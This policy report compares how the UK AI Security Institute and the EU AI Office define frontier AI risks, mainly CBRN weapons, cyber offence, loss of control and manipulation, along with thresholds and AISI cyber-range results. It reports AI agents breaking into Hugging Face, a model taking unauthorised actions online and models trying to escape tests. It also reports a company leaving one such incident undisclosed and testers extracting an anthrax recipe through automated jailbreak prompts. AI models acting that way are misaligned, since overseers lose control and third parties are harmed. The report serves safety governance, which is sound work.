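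Much of the work is trying to defeat a model's safeguards. The Indian Express version of The Star's article describes four testers trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused until they sent it thousands of automated prompts, then gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems and then "report something back to us".

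AISI affects safety most directly when companies fix the vulnerabilities it finds. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all of them were fixed before release. Companies have reason to cooperate because AISI gives them skilled testers who can draw on national security information that the companies lack.

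AISI can also get access to models that are not released to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

Five months later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In a letter published that month, AISI said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete,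 according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Accounts differ on how much access it had lost. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States, whereas The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss. Narayan did not name every model under test, so it is unclear from his announcement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He was confident about future access but said that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

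A company that declines faces no legal penalty. The British government can complain or negotiate, and in this case it had to deal with the US government as well as the company. AISI can still test a model after release, and it needs no permission if anyone can download the weights. But by then customers already have the model, and nobody can recall downloaded weights.

AISI's dependence on goodwill also affects what it can share with the AI Office. In *Looking ahead*, a brief on cooperation between the two bodies, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) recommend that they work together on standards and coordinate evaluations, but stay separate where confidentiality requires it. They point out that AISI handles companies' proprietary information, while the AI Office is a regulator. A provider would have a reason to show AISI less if it thought that everything it showed might end up in a Commission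 investigation.

### What AISI tests and publishes

AISI gives several examples of its research areas. It studies how much a model can help with a cyberattack and how well a model's safeguards prevent misuse. Under "alignment" it studies whether systems behave as their developers intend, and under "control" how people can oversee systems that don't. Its work on autonomy covers models that carry out AI research, copy themselves or evade control. It also studies how AI could influence people's views, and how society can become more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI. AISI works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on dual-use scientific capabilities, including those relevant to chemical and biological weapons.

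AISI publishes reports on individual models, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of test results. It also publishes tools such as Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. In June 2026 it released a joint statement with Germany, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask, and parts of the research software behind its tests.

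None of these publications is a rule or an approval. If AISI tested Kestrel, it might report that the model completed the practice attack in four out of ten attempts and compare this with earlier models' results. AISI has no pass mark, so it would not say that Kestrel had failed.

AISI does, however, make judgements that go well beyond reporting test scores. On 29 November 2026 it sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter, which it published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although it described itself as "highly uncertain". It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter still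 gives no level of ability at which a company should stop.

### The government's 2023 list of practices

The UK has produced something that resembles the Code in content. Days before the Bletchley summit, it published a list of nine practices for frontier companies, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Most of them have a counterpart in the Code:

| Practice in the 2023 paper | Nearest part of the Code |
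|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling (thresholds and safeguards fixed in advance) | Framework and risk acceptance (Commitments 1 and 4) |
| Model evaluations and red teaming (simulated attacks) | Risk analysis (Commitment 3) |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Model Report (Commitment 7) |
| Security controls, including for model weights | Security mitigations (Commitment 6) |
| A reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Monitoring after release (part of Commitment 3) |
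| Identifiers of AI-generated material | No commitment of its own |
| Research on the risks of AI | No commitment of its own |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Safety mitigations (Commitment 5) |
| Controls and audits of training data | Filtering of training data, an optional example under Commitment 5 |

The section on capability scaling comes closest to the Code's rules on tiers. The government suggested that companies set risk thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each and prepare to pause if those safeguards were not ready. It also proposed lower "buffer" thresholds, which serve the same purpose as the Code's safety margin.

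The British paper was more demanding in some respects. It recommended observations specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" whether a model had reached a threshold. The Code requires measurable tiers but does not spell out that test. The government also wanted companies to consult relevant authorities when setting thresholds, and to inform them when a model reached one and again before deployment. Kestrel's provider would therefore have told the authorities about the model's cyber ability before customers got it, whereas under the Code the AI Office may not receive the Model Report until the day of release.

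Even if observers agreed on whether a model had reached a threshold, a company could still have set a lax one. Any competent observer could confirm that Kestrel, with four successes in ten, had not reached the nine that Company B's tier required. To address lax thresholds, the paper proposed consultation and publication, which might have embarrassed Company B but could not have overruled it.

The larger difference is that the paper required nothing of companies. The government called it a "potential menu" and left companies to judge which practices applied to them. A signatory to the Code can choose how to meet many of its commitments, but it can't simply drop one.

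The paper is now mainly of historical interest. The government had said the paper would need regular updates, and in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 companies promised to set thresholds in advance, which was the paper's central idea. No later UK document seems to have replaced its full list. The government published an AI Risk Management Toolkit in September 2026, but the law firm TLT (2026) explains that it is for public sector organisations that buy or use AI.

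A possible successor is a set of new international standards. Burnham announced on 30 November 2026 that AISI would publish details of them for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked companies to work with AISI on the standards but did not require it. If the standards include thresholds, they would be an obvious starting point for definitions shared with the AI Office.

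### The state of UK legislation

The UK has no law specifically on frontier AI. The government's September 2026 AI update listed no bill for one, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for AI legislation the same month. Pressure to legislate had grown after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a published letter, another parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

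Narayan responded to such concerns in his October speech by promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told ITPro that the plans he announced contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*).

A week later, on 19 October, the government went further and tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy, water and health. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, argues that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. The amendment could cover a developer if, for example,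 an energy company used the developer's model.

Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment more mildly, as a way to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The two accounts are compatible, because a broad power can have a modest stated purpose. Much would depend on the secondary legislation that ministers plan to write after consulting industry. Even on Smith's reading, the power would probably be of limited use against biological risks, since the Bill concerns cyber security. Telecompaper also reports that the government wants to restrict information sharing under the Bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which would still allow sharing with EU countries.

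At the end of November the government was still promising to pass the Bill. By then the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had called for a much broader law. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's safety framework. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds, and the second is the lack of statutory powers of access to models. The committee praised AISI's work but noted that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

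The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit a model's deployment or suspend a service. The government does not have to accept these proposals. Twelve days later, Burnham focused in his remarks on an international agreement that he hopes to reach during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

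### What a definition adopted by AISI would do

If AISI defined severe cyber capability as three successes in ten attempts on a practice network, Kestrel, which succeeded four times, would meet the definition. Its provider could still release the model in the UK immediately, without adding safeguards or giving an explanation.

But the definition would affect what AISI does before that morning. Its staff would build the practice network, spend their limited time with Kestrel on that test and tell the provider how far the model had exceeded the threshold. The provider might then strengthen its safeguards, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-5. AISI might pay less attention, or none, to an ability that the definition left out.

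Ministers would hear about the result too. The day after AISI sent its November letter, Burnham quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee and called for international action. He might well have spoken about AI anyway, since he was also dealing with a cyber attack on the work and pensions ministry, but he relied on AISI's assessment. If AISI described Kestrel as having severe cyber capability, a minister could soon repeat the phrase in a speech or a call to the company's chief executive.

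The finding could gain legal weight in the EU. A signatory's Model Report must include any available reports by outside evaluators, so Kestrel's provider might have to give the AI Office an AISI report on the model. The Office could then ask why a model that met AISI's definition had not reached the provider's own tier.

If Parliament adopted the Commons committee's plan, AISI would no longer be the obvious partner for an agreement on thresholds. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the new regulator would enforce the limits, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. The AI Office could still agree with AISI on how to measure Kestrel's ability, but it would have to discuss the acceptable limit with ministers and the regulator.

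## Which risks a shared list would cover

The AI Office and AISI would find it easier to agree on a list of risks than on thresholds or tests. The Code specifies four systemic risks, AISI does research on all four, and the largest AI companies track most of them. But the same heading often covers different things in different lists, and some important risks don't fit neatly under any heading.

### The Code's wording

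The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code defines the four risks roughly as follows:

1. CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to develop, acquire or use such weapons, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve.
2. Loss of control: people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment (a model acting against human intent or values), deception, self-replication, power-seeking, and models that improve themselves or create other models on their own.
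3. Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks, including on critical infrastructure. This again includes lower barriers for attackers or greater impact, for example because a model finds vulnerabilities and writes the code to exploit them.
4. Harmful manipulation: enabling the deliberate distortion of what people believe or do, whether the targets are whole populations or a few powerful decision-makers. The Code is particularly concerned with extended conversations and with influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

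The CBRN and cyber definitions both cover models that put an attack within reach of more people, which raises the number of attempts, and models that make each successful attack worse. Expected harm depends on both the number of attempts and the severity of each successful attack, so the two definitions should be fairly easy to turn into measurements, although neither specifies how large a change is "significant". Loss of control, unlike CBRN and cyber attacks, does not require an attacker.

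Beyond these four, a signatory must look for systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, economic security, democratic processes and non-human welfare. The signatory lists candidate risks, examines the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic.

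When compiling its list of risks, the provider must take into account relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Findings from institutes like AISI could therefore influence a signatory's list without a new agreement between the EU and the UK.

### The lists side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cyber attacks because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, the company dropped that category in February 2026. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, with existential threats as one example, and leaves legal definitions to separate documents. One of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework, covers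 cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anyone who compared only the main policy with the Code would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had stopped managing cyber risk.

OpenAI also has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a new version in August 2026. But OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold.

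OpenAI wrote its second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with both the Code and Californian law. It uses the Code's four headings, and its definitions of CBRN and cyber risk repeat the Code's almost word for word.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats CBRN, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation as forms of misuse, and groups automated AI research with misalignment. The company cites the UK government's 2023 list of practices as an influence.

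According to Anterola and colleagues' summary, California's law, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyber attack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A cyber attack in which a criminal directed the model through every step would therefore seem to fall outside the Californian definition but within the Code's.

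| Risk | The Code | AISI | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Specified risk | Research area | Two thresholds | Tiers | Thresholds | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Specified risk | Not among its published examples | Compliance framework only | In its definition, but not its tiers | Part of the CBRN thresholds | Yes |
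| Cyber attacks | Specified risk | Research area | Compliance framework only | Tiers | Threshold | Yes, without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Specified risk | Research on alignment, control and autonomy | Threshold for misaligned AI | Mostly exploratory tiers | Threshold for stealth and situational awareness | Yes, as evading control |
| Automated AI research | Source of risk, and part of loss of control | Part of its work on autonomy | Threshold | Separate category in one framework, part of loss of control in the other | Two thresholds | No |
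| Manipulation | Specified risk | Research area | Not listed | Heading without tiers | Exploratory threshold | No |
| Discrimination | Example to consider | Outside its focus since 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Child sexual abuse material | Example to consider | Part of its remit | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No |

### Systemic risk and security risk

The AI Office and AISI also differ over what makes a risk serious enough to include. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the Union market and be able to spread at scale. AISI focuses on security. It doesn't have to show that a risk affects a market, and it can study crimes such as fraud, which criminals may be able to commit with an older model.

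The Code treats the four specified risks as systemic from the outset, so a signatory has to assess them without first applying the market test, which would mean showing that each risk would affect the market. None of the four definitions mentions the market either, so AISI could adopt the wording as it stands.

Suppose criminals use Kestrel to shut down a hospital in Leeds. The attack might have no effect on the Union market, but criminals could use Kestrel just as easily against a hospital in Dublin. Both bodies would therefore have reason to treat the same ability as dangerous, even though only one of them would be concerned with the Leeds attack.

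The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities causes more difficulty, mainly for the five wider types of risk. Ordinary models can cause many of the harms the Code gives as examples, such as hateful content and breaches of privacy. The Code's chairs asked the Commission to set enforcement priorities under which the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. If the Commission did so, many of these examples would matter much less in practice, and the EU's working list would move closer to AISI's.

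### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is hard to classify because it can harm people only indirectly, through what faster progress makes possible. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as one of 14 capabilities that can be a source of systemic risk, alongside others such as using tools and planning far ahead. It also mentions self-improvement in its entry on the risk of loss of control.

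Companies generally give automated research more prominence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set separate thresholds for it. Anthropic also named it as one of four catastrophic risks in a proposal for regulation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. OpenAI tracks it separately in its older framework but includes it under loss of control in the one it wrote for regulators. Self-improvement is supposedly the best-developed part of the newer framework's loss-of-control tiers, but none of the three tier descriptions mentions AI research by name.

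There is a reasonable case for the Code's approach of placing automated research under loss of control. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports on a blog post in which OpenAI argued that if AI systems do more of the research, people may struggle to monitor or direct it and may lose practical control. On this view, automated research is one of the main routes to losing control.

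Automated AI research can also cause harm while people remain in control. Anterola and colleagues point out that it has no single path to harm and could worsen other risks, including the concentration of power. Anthropic's threshold covers research in energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, because rapid progress in any of them could upset the global balance of power. If a government used perfectly obedient models to do a decade of weapons research in a year, it could upset that balance without losing control of the models. A signatory might include this risk under "concentration of power", one of the Code's wider examples, but would first have to decide that the risk was systemic.

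A shared list should therefore include automated AI research as an ability that both bodies measure separately, and name loss of control as one of the harms it could cause. AISI already studies automated AI research as part of its work on autonomy. The AI Office could ask signatories to cover it in their tiers for loss of control, which the Code requires them to define in terms of capabilities. This would probably need only guidance, not an amendment to the Code.

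### Mass persuasion

Harmful manipulation has the weakest support of the four specified risks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework included persuasion, but the company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. It called for OpenAI to restore persuasion, at least as a research category.

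OpenAI's framework for regulators includes the risk again, but the published text sets no tiers for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring how people use a model after release addresses influence operations better than testing it beforehand. This view is reasonable, since the success of such operations depends on accounts, audiences and repetition as well as on the model. However, the Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks. OpenAI describes the document as a public summary, so the version it gave the AI Office may include tiers for this risk.

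Google DeepMind sets a threshold for models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

The definitions differ too. The Code covers attempts to influence a few powerful people as well as whole populations. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A model that persuaded one finance minister to make a disastrous decision would clearly fit the Code's definition but would not resemble any of OpenAI's examples.

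The Code's emphasis on influence that people cannot detect may also be too narrow. Lena-Maria Böswald of the research organisation Interface told Soares that AI can be persuasive even when users know they are talking to a chatbot. If so, testing only for hidden influence would miss some of the danger.

Manipulation can stay on a shared list because the Code already requires signatories to assess it and AISI studies how AI could affect people's views. But the two bodies should mark it as provisional. They could agree on what to study long before they agreed on how much persuasive ability is too much. Disputes over when persuasion becomes manipulation would also quickly involve freedom of speech, which AISI has said it will not focus on.

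### Discrimination and fundamental rights

Suppose Kestrel ranks job applicants and consistently puts women below equally qualified men. The Code lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, and it includes non-discrimination among the interests at stake. If thousands of firms used Kestrel, the same bias would affect applicants across the Union, so the harm could well spread at scale and affect the market.

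Unfair ranking of job applicants would probably fail the Code's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, because a much weaker model can also rank applicants unfairly. The Code treats wide reach as contributing to systemic risk, but not as a substitute for this requirement. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover recruitment, suit this kind of harm better.

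Some violations of fundamental rights could pass all three tests. A very capable model might identify a government's anonymous critics by connecting scraps of writing and location data in ways no earlier system could. The Code's list of capabilities includes those that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". The EU therefore has good reason to keep considering rights when it looks for systemic risks, even if most everyday discrimination does not count as one.

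AISI has no similar reason to include discrimination, because bias has been outside its focus since 2025. The three companies' frameworks and SB 53 don't list discrimination as a category either. Discrimination and most other harms to rights belong in an EU-only annex. If the AI Office insisted on putting them in the shared list, AISI would have to take on work that ministers had given to others, or agree to categories it did not intend to test.

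### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face suggests that the categories may overlap. Agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the company's systems, which OpenAI had not expected and called an unprecedented cyber incident. According to Soares, experts thought it illustrated both the loss of control over advanced AI and the use of models for cyber attacks.

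Neither of the Code's definitions fits perfectly. The agents plainly had offensive cyber ability, but the definition of cyber offence is mainly about enabling attacks, and its first example is lower barriers for malicious actors. No malicious person was using the agents. Loss of control describes the cause better, since OpenAI had failed to direct its models reliably. But that label alone leaves out the agents' hacking ability, without which they would have posed much less of a threat to Hugging Face.

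How a company classifies a risk can determine whether its rules apply. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards to reduce misuse risks, such as cyber attacks, to an acceptable level only before a model's external release. For misalignment risks, it also requires this before high-risk internal use. OpenAI's framework for regulators similarly covers some internal use, but only for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. If a company classified a similar escape from an internal test purely as a cyber risk, these rules on internal use might not apply.

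The label also affects which safeguards seem relevant. A company worried about criminal customers can vet them, train its model to refuse their requests and monitor their accounts. None of this would restrain an agent during a test with no customers. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI tightened its test environments, network access and permissions, according to eWeek. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported that Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. Both companies were responding to a control problem, even though it had come to light through hacking.

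OpenAI's tiers would also lead to different answers depending on whether an assessor chose the cyber or the loss-of-control label. OpenAI presents its cyber tiers as measurable thresholds for making decisions, but calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, so an assessor who chose the loss-of-control label would have to rely more on judgement.

How a company labels an event can determine whether anyone outside hears about it. In spring 2026 OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site, and the company did not disclose it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's later explanation that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company then promised criteria for reporting unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach, and in September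 it published six reports on misaligned behaviour. The label should matter less under the Code, because the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, not the risk category.

Companies and testers have since found other cases that belong in both categories. In one, a test of hacking ability also produced evidence about control. AISI reported in August that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the test, according to CNA. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model did not need to escape.

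Anthropic seems to have interpreted its own incidents in a similar way. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a second-hand source, reported that the company cited recent cyber incidents when it raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions.

A shared list should keep offensive cyber ability and loss of control as separate categories, but it must let one event count under both. The AI Office and AISI could record separately what the model could do and whether a person had directed it to do so. The Hugging Face intrusion would then count as evidence of both risks, and a company could not avoid the rules for one by labelling an event as the other.

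### The common core and the annex

The lists overlap less than they appear to from their headings. Anterola and colleagues describe cyber attacks, biological risk and automated AI research as the three categories the main companies track, but also report that Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Chemical and biological weapons are the only risks in the table that appear in every list without major qualification.

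Even the agreement on CBRN mostly concerns chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI says it concentrates on these because much of the information needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. A company cannot fully study nuclear risk outside a classified setting. AISI and the AI Office could keep all four kinds of weapon in their definition, since the Code requires it, but national security agencies would have to do much of the work on nuclear risk.

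The similar wording is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because OpenAI wrote its definitions to comply with the Code. They show that a company can work with the Code's language, but not that it reached the same view independently. It is more encouraging that OpenAI could fit the Code and California's SB 53 into one document by combining their definitions. Its definition of loss of control includes both the failure to direct or shut down a model, from the Code, and the list of crimes from SB 53. AISI and the AI Office could do the same where their definitions differ in scope but do not conflict.

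A workable shared list would include chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence and loss of control as full categories, and harmful manipulation as a provisional one. It would also include automated AI research as a capability to be measured in its own right. The Code's existing wording could define all of these with few changes, so signatories would not need a second set of definitions.

The EU-only annex would cover discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment and the rest of the open-ended search across the five wider types. It would also keep the Act's market test, which the shared definitions do not need. AISI might want its own annex for fraud and other criminal misuse. Child sexual abuse material could go in both annexes, because both the AI Office and AISI have reason to address it. However, a frontier capability threshold would be of little use against a crime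 that much weaker models can assist.

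## Thresholds for cyber attacks and a proposed common minimum

Cyber offence has the best public test data of any risk on the shared list. AISI has tested at least ten models on the same simulated attack, and in July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed using that attack to set a minimum threshold for every company. This minimum would sit beneath the companies' own thresholds, which currently measure different things.

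### What the companies' thresholds measure

OpenAI defines two cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that attackers could use in practice. It reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it can find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

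Google DeepMind has a single threshold, which depends on consequences. A model reaches it by helping with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company measures additional harm against a world without generative AI, so on a natural reading it could not dismiss the harm because a competitor's model offers the same help. OpenAI's thresholds don't specify a baseline for comparison.

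Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyber attacks. Version 2.2 described a worrying level of cyber ability but left the exact threshold and safeguards open. Version 3.0 dropped the category, and Anthropic had not restored it as of version 3.2, which was in place by April 2026.

Anterola and colleagues took OpenAI's wording from its April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's from its September 2025 framework. OpenAI's September 2026 assessment of its Astra model still used both routes to Critical, in almost the same words. The 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's framework also keeps a cyber threshold.

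OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same danger, so a common threshold at that level looks feasible. But an outsider would struggle to apply either, because it is unclear what counts as "reasonably" well defended or as "severe" harm. This problem is widespread. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

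### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, show what these differences can lead to.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) sets out why the company treated the model as High but not Critical. Given 16 attempts at each of OpenAI's 15 practice networks, the model succeeded at least once on 14 of them, compared with 11 for its predecessor. In another test, it spent several days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software such as browsers. It found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI counted this result as evidence for High and against Critical. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that the model could significantly help a novice or moderately skilled attacker but was weaker at skills such as operational security.

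According to Anterola and colleagues, the classification led OpenAI to add safeguards and start a trusted access programme. Mythos Preview was at least as capable in AISI's tests and would have met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model triggered nothing under it.

The two companies' formal responses differed, but Anthropic was at least as cautious as OpenAI. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. However, nobody could have predicted Anthropic's decision from its policy, and the policy does not require the company to do the same next time. A common minimum would have required extra safeguards for both models.

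### AISI's 32-step attack

The test behind the proposal is a practice network, or range, called The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's ranges contain weaknesses common in real companies, such as unpatched software, badly configured machines and reused passwords.

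The test is easier than a real attack because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Completing the range therefore does not by itself show that a model can attack "hardened" targets, as OpenAI's Critical threshold requires.

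AISI limits each attempt to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The table combines results from AISI, OpenAI, and Anterola and colleagues.

| Model | Attempts with up to 100 million tokens | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None (10 with up to 10 million) | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 | About 11 | 0 |
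| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | Not stated | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 22 | 1, 2 or 3 (sources differ) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 10 | Not stated | 6 |

The sources disagree on how many of ten attempts GPT-5.5 completed. Anterola and colleagues give two, citing page 33 of the system card, while the web edition of OpenAI's card gives one. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave three. None of them explains the discrepancy. AISI had access to both a launch version and a version that refused fewer requests, so the counts may come from different versions or separate rounds of testing. AISI's figure is the best to use because it is the latest and comes from the body that ran the test.

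With only ten attempts, the discrepancy may mean very little, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed once about 27% of the time, twice about 30% of the time and three times about 20% of the time.

The difference between the two results for Mythos Preview is easier to explain, because AISI tested two versions of the model. The earlier version completed the range three times in ten, and the later one six times in ten. The later version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It did so three times in ten. The Decoder reported that partners had received the later version too. Anterola and colleagues use the figure of six in ten in their account of April, but AISI's April report gave three in ten. A common threshold would have to apply to each version of a model, because versions with the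 same name can differ in capability.

Results also depend on the token limit. Anterola and colleagues cite research on the range in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI expects further gains beyond 100 million, especially for recent models. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed at 500 million. A fixed limit makes results comparable, but attackers aren't bound by it. If tokens become cheaper, the test will increasingly understate what attackers can afford to do.

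### From ability to expected harm

OpenAI measures ability and Google DeepMind measures harm, so Anterola and colleagues built a model to convert one into the other. They divide cyber crime into ten pathways, ranging from mass phishing by unskilled criminals to attacks on critical infrastructure by states. For each pathway, they calculate expected harm with and without AI, then subtract the second figure from the first. They add up the differences and multiply by a number for the release condition:

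added harm = s × sum of (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. The multiplier s is exposure, the share of the potential harm that remains under a given release condition. It is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public API.

One example is ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals typically lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The assumed baseline is 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed and cause $4 million of harm each, or $100 billion in total. The calculation assumes that public access to Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed because the later version completed AISI's range six times in ten. The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

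Unlike the formula, this calculation counts only the extra attempts and leaves out any help the model gives to criminals who would have attacked anyway. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm on this pathway would be (55,000 × 0.6 − 50,000 × 0.5) × $4 million, or $32 billion.

Across all ten pathways, the baseline comes to $500 billion a year and the added harm under public access to $67.9 billion. The release condition then makes an enormous difference:

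| Release condition | Exposure multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Downloadable weights get a multiplier above 1 because users can copy the model, remove its safeguards and build it into automated attack tools. The multiplier for vetted customers depends on the attacker, because identity checks would stop nearly all unskilled criminals, but a state can pose as a legitimate company.

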